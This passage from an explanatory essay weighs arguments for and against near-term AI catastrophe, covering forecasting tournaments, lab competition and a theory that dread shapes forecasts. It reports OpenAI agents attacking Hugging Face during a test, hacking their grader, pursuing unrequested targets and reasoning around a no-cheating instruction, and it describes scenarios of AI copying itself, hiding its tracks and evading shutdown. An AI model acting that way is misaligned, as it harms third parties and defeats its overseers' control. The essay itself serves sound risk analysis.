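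Anthropic could make two years of progress every year for a long time without setting off a runaway. A runaway requires each generation of models to speed up work on the next by more than the work gets harder. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. People still run the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

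The need for real-world testing may also slow AI progress. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses Arvind Narayanan's idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, which takes time and willing test subjects. That seems right for cars, but it is less reassuring about AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

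### Nobody can yet reliably give a very capable system human aims

Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic doesn't have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who signed the employees' letter said part of the difficulty is that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

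Near-term catastrophe became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". They went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* singles out one agent that reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet.

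Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a future group of agents that disregard instructions in the same way but are much more capable. The incident is good evidence that training doesn't reliably make agents stay within their instructions, but weaker evidence about their lasting aims. Agents that will break rules to get a good grade don't necessarily seek power for its own sake, let alone aim to kill people.

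It's also possible that OpenAI was careless. Whether the cause was negligence or uncontrollable technology matters a great deal here, although Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls the distinction irrelevant to his point about politics. If negligence was the whole problem, companies can fix it with better isolation and closer monitoring, and Amodei's hope of making the risk very small is reasonable. Soares thinks such security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. The July agents were far below that level, so the incident can't settle the disagreement.

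### Competition discourages caution

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing ahead, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to AI companies, none of which can easily slow down alone.

Anthropic's own conduct is some of the best evidence for this. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's assessment, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, while his company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At the end of November he announced a first small step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) was scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the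 frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

Companies don't always put competition first, though. After the July attack OpenAI halted some work, according to Altman, and Anthropic let METR examine data it could have kept private. The dilemma also depends on what the competitors believe. Someone who was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would gain nothing by building it first and would gladly stop if their rivals did. The pressure to race is strongest on people who think the risk is real but modest and that a rival would handle it worse. That fits what several company leaders say about themselves.

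Governments could change the incentives with rules that bind everyone at once. But in September 2026 the two that matter most, the US and China, didn't seem keen. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Mistakes might be permanent

Engineers normally learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers make later planes safer. This works only because the investigators are still alive and in charge after the crash. People who fear superintelligence think its first serious failure might leave no one in that position.

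Soares says such a failure could begin with an AI learning to hide its tracks, copying itself and increasing its own intelligence. The AI would then develop its own technology, until automated factories and data centres covered the continents and crowded humanity out. Amodei's milder, nearer-term fear in September was that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

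A botnet like that would be a disaster, but people could recover from it. Nothing in the 2026 evidence shows how an AI would get from there to killing everyone, and the claim that it could rests mostly on reasoning about what a much smarter opponent might do. So far people have survived AI's failures and learned from them. The July attack led to investigations and helped persuade Amodei to change his mind about slowing down. A pessimist can reply that this pattern holds for systems that people can still stop. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* adds that the public might never have heard about the attack if Hugging Face hadn't disclosed it.

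### From the steps to a probability

The argument rests on five claims: that capabilities will keep rising fast, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, that alignment will still be unsolved, that competition will prevent enough caution, and that the resulting failure will be permanent. If someone gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. At 60% each it is about 8%, and at 95% each it is 77%. People who agree on the outline of the argument but differ moderately about every step can therefore end up on opposite sides of the divide Soares described.

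Multiplying like this can make the estimate too low or too high. Splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower the answer, because few people will give any single step 99%. But a good story makes every step feel likely, and people easily forget to multiply. Some of the claims also aren't necessary, since a single careless company could cause a catastrophe without any race.

### Who is saying this publicly

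Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on the early, large-scale stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. The public was already anxious about AI, and the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Hubinger replied with his figure of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another safety lead at Anthropic, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that senior employees tended to be more worried (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

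Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

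Coxon gave no evidence that anyone could check. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post was vague and named no specific wrongdoing. But Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Anthropic's staff are also not a random sample of AI experts, since many of them, according to Amodei, joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

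The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July with 1,224 signatures. It warns of "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its wording was ambiguous on purpose so that people with different fears could sign.

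Signing it therefore reveals little about anybody's P(doom). Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to survive. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are of all employees, many of whom don't work on AI models.

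Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself.

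The more pessimistic think a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown probably needs an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

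### Why people prioritise the worlds where AI comes soon

Some people who think AGI will probably take decades still spend most of their effort preparing for it to come within a few years. This can make sense, because if AGI does take decades, there will be time to prepare for that later.

In this invented example, David gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. He thinks a year of safety work now would do ten times as much good if AGI arrives in that period as it would if AGI arrives later, because few people are ready now and nobody will get a second chance, whereas later more people will be working on the problem and they will know more. Early arrival then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected good and later arrival contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case accounts for about 71% of the expected value of David's work. More generally, if *p* is the chance of early arrival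 and *k* is how many times as much good the work does in that case, the early case's share is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

None of this makes an early arrival more likely. David should use 71% when he chooses a research project but 20% when he decides whether to save for retirement, because his savings don't become ten times more important if AGI comes soon. He could easily confuse the two, because someone who spends every working day on plans for 2030 may well start to feel that AGI will arrive then.

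The factor of ten is the weak part of David's calculation. Amodei gives one reason it could be large. He believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If AGI is decades away, today's safety research might look similarly misdirected by then. But some work, such as training researchers or building international institutions, takes decades to pay off and may be worth more in the later worlds. And if AGI arrived too early for anyone to do anything useful, work aimed at that case would be worth very little. With a factor of one half, the early worlds' share falls to 11%.

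Some preparations are useful whenever AGI comes. Ball signed the employees' letter on the grounds that people need a plan for slowing AI down before they know whether they will use it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews from late 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people and most interviewees had slightly lengthened their timelines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Toner thought AGI at any time in the next thirty years would justify having many people work on the problem.

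David's more specific reason for concentrating on the next five years holds only if the chance of early AGI isn't tiny. If he put that chance at only 1% and kept his factor of ten, the early worlds' share would be about 9%, and he would do better to spend most of his time on the later ones.

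## The case that near-term catastrophe is unlikely

Sceptics about near-term AI catastrophe make three different claims. Some think AGI is still a long way off. Others expect AGI but don't think it would wipe out humanity. Still others think nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well enough to act on the estimate. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

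Several prominent critics argue instead that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) list the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among them. Such talk could be a distraction even if extinction were likely, so the argument doesn't help anyone estimate the danger.

### Doubts that AGI is near

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's September 2026 article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He could be right about language models, and AGI could still arrive soon if AI companies combine them with something else that works. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has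 arrived*. Someone could agree with him about Astra and still expect AGI the following year.

Besides comparing METR's chart with workplace data, Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the two results cover different companies and different work.

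The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and computing power. He is still worried about AGI, and in his book *The Precipice* he guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120.

If these four are right, catastrophe is less likely in the next ten years, but AGI itself is no safer. In the earlier example, Carla's estimate of the ten-year risk would fall from 6% back to 1%, while her estimate of the risk if AGI arrives would still be 10%.

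### Doubts that AGI would be catastrophic

Some people expect very capable AI and still think extinction is very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 debate between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried expert an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried experts put it at 20%.

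The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and many people could survive even if an AI killed a large part of humanity. They also expected people to work out how to align and control AI, and saw too little evidence that AI would want to harm people on a large scale. Some added that an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones.

Their number is low partly because Rosenberg and colleagues defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive and fairly prosperous, which many people would call an existential catastrophe. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave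 that a 1% chance and the median worried expert 32%, so most of the disagreement remains even when the scenario allows for many survivors.

People can build AI, test it and decide how much of it to release. Large mammals had no such control over humans, so their extinction on most continents after humans appeared isn't a very close comparison. The worried experts cited it as an example of how less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Human control over AI will only help, though, if people exercise it well before AI becomes too capable to stop.

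### Doubts that anyone can know the probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star and two are blank, so at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, one in six, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The upper figure, four in six, is Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Someone who has to give a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure doesn't show the gap.

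An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might mean that a quarter of the possibilities point to catastrophe, three quarters point to safety, and nothing is unknown. But an expert who knows almost nothing could give the same number. If they assign 0.1% to evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence for safety and 99.6% to ignorance, a quarter of their evidence still points to catastrophe.

The wording of a question can also change estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the public's estimates were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably affected less, but agreed that there had been too little research on very low probabilities.

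All this is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, including very low ones, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high", and so thought governments should respond to both in exactly the same way.

### Multiplying the steps

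Several sceptics in that debate argued that many things would all have to go wrong before AI could wipe out humanity. For example, AGI might have to arrive soon, become far more capable than people, acquire aims that conflict with human survival, escape its developers' control, obtain the means to kill everyone, and defeat every attempt to stop it. If each of these six steps is 70% likely, the chance of catastrophe is only about 12% (0.7⁶), though someone who gives those odds may feel that it is more likely than not.

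This arithmetic could also explain the gap between the two sides. With six equally likely steps, the worried experts' median of 20% implies a chance of about 76% for each step, and the sceptics' median of 0.12% implies about 33%. The worried experts' median is more than 160 times the sceptics', but they would rate each step only a little over twice as likely.

The calculation works only if each 70% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often estimate each step separately, which can lead to errors because the steps are correlated. Whatever makes an AI hard to align may also make it hard to contain. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard to control, giving every step a 95% chance, or fairly easy to control, giving every step a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all six is now half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.45⁶.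 That is about 37%, roughly three times the 12% from multiplying six 70% chances.

There may also be several routes to disaster. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* first sets out the argument it criticises, the last part of which needs only one of several things to be true. For example, an AI might destroy humanity quickly because it became extraordinarily intelligent, or because a mind only mildly better than ours could think of something highly destructive. Suppose that three routes share the first three of the six steps and then separate, and that each still has a 12% chance of leading to catastrophe. If the later steps on each route are independent of those on the others, the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe is about 25%.

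The worried experts also reversed the argument, saying that survival would require many things to go right. If there were six such things and each had a 70% chance, humanity would have a 12% chance of surviving. The arithmetic is equally valid in both directions, so we can't use it to decide which outcome to treat as the default.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics had left this point out when they summarised the other side's case. Another commenter thought that worried people have to rely on long arguments because they are predicting something with no precedent. A third accepted this but replied that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is fair as a starting point, but it counts for less when several companies are spending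 huge sums to build the unprecedented technology.

### Sempere's reasons for distrust

The forecaster Nuño Sempere explained his doubts in a 2023 essay, "My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence". He still thought the risk was important but was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070.

One of his reasons is selection. People who find the case for doom convincing are more likely than those who find it weak to study it, take jobs working on it and come up with new arguments for it. A survey of specialists will therefore find many worried people, whether or not the case is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament may have had this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters,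 so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. "Goal" is one such concept. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal in the weak sense that they tried to get a good grade. A superintelligence that killed everyone to protect its plans would have a goal in a much stronger sense. An argument that starts with the weak sense and ends with the strong one can look valid at every step and still be wrong.

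His other worry is that social pressure pushes estimates up. In a group whose most respected members are very frightened, someone who gives a low estimate may look naive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk. That would make sense if they mostly talked to people who agreed with them. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for confirming evidence when their forecasts won't be tested soon.

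Sceptics have similar problems. Superforecasters made their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within two years, where it is usually safe to assume that little will change. Selection and social pressure are good reasons to give less weight to the number of specialists who are worried, but they can't show that the specialists' arguments are wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. They could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%.

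Both groups' estimates are far below those of people who expect doom soon. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance by 2100 can't give it more than 3% by 2035, whereas Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade. But the tournament finished before ChatGPT came out, and the experts might give higher estimates now.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggested that many participants were barely familiar with the arguments about AI beforehand, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

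### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already finished the debate between sceptics and worried experts when Alexander made this suggestion in July 2023. The participants had eight weeks to discuss only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and worried experts whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe from AI above 10%. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Pairs from opposite sides met on video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

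The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even that small change didn't come mainly from the debate. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement probably doesn't come from simple misunderstanding.

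The gap between the medians is large partly because the researchers chose people who disagreed. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried expert 2.4%. The 20% figure shouldn't be taken as expert opinion in general, because the researchers found the worried experts through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the wider EA community. A journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

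The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the median worried expert gave 40%. The worried experts put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the millennium. The worried experts' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

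### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. A useful event has to be reasonably likely as well as important, because people can't expect to learn much from one that almost certainly won't happen. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance of each event and of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if that event happened. Before considering these events, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.1% and the worried experts' was 25%.

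| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
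| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Each group would learn the most if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, and the worried experts would relax a great deal if alignment researchers became less worried. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the worried experts' fears, but it would make no difference to the median sceptic.

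Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, their median estimate would rise to 1.3%. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to what they asked for than any theoretical argument, but it hurt nobody and didn't demonstrate all the abilities in the table's first row.

If evaluators found that AI had those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. The finding would hardly change the estimates of the worried experts, who already thought it fairly likely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning what the evaluators found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and worried expert. Some popular topics wouldn't help narrow the gap. For example, the median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate if American economic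 growth averaged 4% a year until 2030.

### Forecasters have underestimated AI

People who worry about AI can reply that superforecasters have been badly wrong about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reviews the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to be resolved. AI did much better than participants expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). It also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030.

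| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all the questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. So although the superforecasters were less worried about extinction and further off about AI progress, their errors about AI don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The superforecasters didn't underestimate every technology, either. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

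Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

The record of underestimating AI progress counts most against the view that AGI is far away. How much it should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on why they consider extinction unlikely. The sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

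The sceptics didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, and one of them said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If they are as wrong about that date as superforecasters were about the Olympiad, some of the danger they expect in later centuries may come in this one. Sceptics who rely on there being plenty of time therefore have good reason to raise their estimates. The Olympiad result gives much less reason to do so to those who think that people will keep AI under control, or that killing everyone is too hard.

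## The view that dread shapes the forecasts

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, thinks people debating near-term catastrophe should look at the feelings of those making the forecasts as well as at AI itself. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and belonged to the rationalist community from 2011 until he mostly left in late 2018. In "Here's the Exit" (2022) and *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he suggests that many people who fear AI were frightened before they knew about it, and that doom predictions spread partly because they are frightening.

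In the discussion under the later essay, his best guess was that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated".

### An old fear with a new object

When Valentine's parents were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. When they later heard about the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar, they thought it was the same thing again. Valentine's father theorized that people know they will die but can't bear to think about it, so they turn plausible problems into threats to everyone.

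Valentine suspects that the fear can start in infancy. A baby whom nobody comforts may grow into an adult who can't remember the distress, because it came before words, but who finds the whole world faintly horrifying. The adult then attaches that horror to AI. When other people agree that things are terrible, the adult feels partly heard, but the early distress still hasn't been comforted, so the adult has to describe things as even worse the next time.

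In "Here's the Exit", Valentine argued that someone might think about AI to avoid an older pain, and blame AI for whatever pain they still noticed. He compared this to alcoholism, in which someone drinks to numb a feeling, leaves its cause untouched, and so drinks again. He saw basically no point in such a person working on AI risk until they had faced the pain, because they couldn't tell solving a problem from distracting themselves.

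Many readers disliked how certain Valentine sounded. One found the idea plausible for some people but objected that he had written as though anyone terrified of AI must be living in an illusion. *Consider chilling out in 2028* is more tentative. Valentine says he isn't sure any of this is happening, and in his replies he treats the unhappy infant as only one example of how a fixation on doom could arise without good evidence. Disproving the part about infancy would therefore not refute most of his suspicion.

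Some anecdotes make it plausible that fear about the world can be distress from another source. One reader thought that two people they knew who panicked about the environment were really anxious for other reasons, and that worrying about the planet let them explain the feeling without talking to a friend or seeing a doctor. In the spring of 2021, an essayist in London's EA community met a PhD student who was horrified that AI was going to kill him, and lonely because nobody in his lab took the idea seriously. The essayist suspected that lockdown contributed more to his distress than AI did.

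By February 2023 the essayist was waking up most mornings with a vague sense of doom. They could think of several causes, including the new AI models and the posts they had been reading about timelines, but also the dark winter, an anxious temperament and the lack of future funding for the project that provided their income. At a family lunch that Easter, they found it easier to talk about AI doom than about their career.

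A year later, the student had left his PhD and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him. Valentine's theory might suggest a different outcome, because if loneliness had been sustaining the belief, the belief should have weakened as he recovered. Loneliness could still have made him receptive to the belief initially. The belief could also have caused the loneliness, since he blamed his loneliness on his colleagues' indifference.

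### How frightening forecasts could spread

Valentine's other claim is about which predictions people repeat, and it could be true even if every forecaster were calm and honest. Suppose that 10 out of 100 forecasters expect AGI within three years and the other 90 expect it later. If readers share each early forecast five times as often as each later one, the early forecasts get 50 shares for every 90 the later ones get. About 36% of the forecasts people see will then be early ones, although only 10% of forecasters made them.

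The claim about individuals could also be true even if dread does not shape the forecasts. Someone might be terrified of AI because of an unhappy childhood and still give the same date as everybody else, or never post a forecast.

The comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028* give some support to the claim about spreading. One commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Valentine had not known this and had heard almost only people worrying about the next few years. Another commenter noted that *AI 2027* had its own website with elaborate animations, help from Scott Alexander and a YouTube video about it. That could explain why it was better known than forecasts with later dates, but the same advantages might have made a cheerful scenario well known too.

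The first commenter agreed that very short timelines got too much of the coverage, but saw a good reason to concentrate on them, because people have to act now if AGI might come very soon. Someone else replied that this reason probably wasn't what made the early forecasts popular. They argued that readers should first correct for the popularity and then decide how much extra attention the early scenarios deserve. That seems right. David, in the earlier example, had grounds for giving 71% of his attention to early AGI, but the posts that people happened to share were very unlikely to give him the same proportion.

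Valentine also wondered whether the team behind *AI 2027* had chosen a close date to scare people. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He had since moved his median to the end of 2028, and said it was "really nice, psychologically" for his timelines to be getting longer again. This is some evidence that he wasn't attached to an early date, though his scenario could still have spread for reasons he didn't intend.

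Readers may also infer more certainty than a forecaster expressed. Valentine thinks most people can't make much use of a 10% chance of disaster and round it to either "won't happen" or "will happen". A scenario that a forecaster considers merely possible could then, without anyone lying, become what everyone expects after enough retellings.

Valentine worries most about claims that nobody can check. One commenter, who sometimes ran a quarter of a million requests to language models in a day, believed that a single insight could close at least half of the remaining distance to AGI. They wouldn't say what it was, in case somebody built it. Valentine answered that he couldn't distinguish an honest report from an idea that had spread because it was scary, so he would mostly ignore it. Another reader complained that others could refute the idea if the commenter explained it. The commenter had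 at least written down specific predictions and stored them privately. Keeping quiet is reasonable if the idea is dangerous, but the same secrecy would also protect a bad idea from criticism, so a reader who knows nothing else should hardly change their timeline.

The spread of dread can explain the mood on a forum better than it can explain a survey. AI Impacts counts each researcher's answer once, however often others repeat it, and its combined forecast of when machines will be able to do every task still moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Popular forecasts may have influenced some of the researchers, just as alarm on LessWrong may have brought new forecasters to Metaculus in April 2022. But these effects are indirect, and AI also improved a great deal in those years.

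### Do people talk about timelines too much?

Valentine wanted to wait until 2028 to check his theory, but one commenter thought there was plenty of evidence already. In their view, timelines matter much more to people emotionally than strategically, while interpretability, the technical work of finding out what happens inside AI models, matters more strategically. Valentine's theory is therefore supported if people spend more time on timelines than strategy can justify, and weakened if they put more effort into interpretability than its emotional appeal can explain. The commenter thought AI safety included both people guided by emotion and people guided by strategy, and guessed that the first group was the majority, but didn't count them.

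The comparison is a good idea, but it needs an independent measure of how much attention timelines deserve. A date affects whether someone should train students for ten years or write an emergency plan this month. Dates are also fun to argue about. Plenty of people follow election odds far more closely than their one vote could justify, and few of us would explain that by what happened to them in infancy.

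Other commenters proposed different motives. One thought the end of the world could be an excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes. Another suspected that people enjoy belonging to a specially enlightened group. A third thought that people with unusual concerns feel alone, and that worrying about short timelines together gives them some sense of shared purpose. The same commenter claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on LessWrong, yet had much longer timelines. Valentine replied that most trauma doesn't lead to alcoholism either, so this case was only slight evidence against his view. That's fair, but by the same reasoning, finding a traumatised person with short timelines would support his view only slightly.

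### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A person may believe their house is on fire because they are always anxious about fires, and still be right. One commenter remembered that at the start of the Covid pandemic, people told them to stop worrying, pointing out that earlier scares had come to nothing. That advice, which sounded much like Valentine's, was wrong.

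Another commenter said the trauma theory was too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is mistaken without first showing that they are. Valentine denied this, saying he was asking people to agree on a way to check. He also argued that a compelling case for doom can't show whether we are heading for disaster or are just terrified people who find such cases compelling.

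A commenter objected that terrified people may be either doomed or safe, and so may calm people. If terror has spoiled some of the arguments, the commenter said, we should rely on those arguments less, but that leaves us uncertain rather than safe. Someone who started from a 5–20% chance of doom within ten years would still have good reason to work on the problem. Another commenter added that strong evidence still counts unless the distortion is overwhelming, and cited recent examples of AI models misbehaving and a 2023 statement in which many prominent AI researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

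The cause of a belief matters when the believer's word is our only evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Elena, an AI researcher, warns a friend who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If she would give this warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, her friend should now put the chance at about 47%. But if she is so anxious that she would give it 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, he should only go up to about 14%. He needs to allow for her anxiety only while he is relying on her judgement. Once she shows him her evidence, he can assess it for himself.

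### Comfort is a motive too

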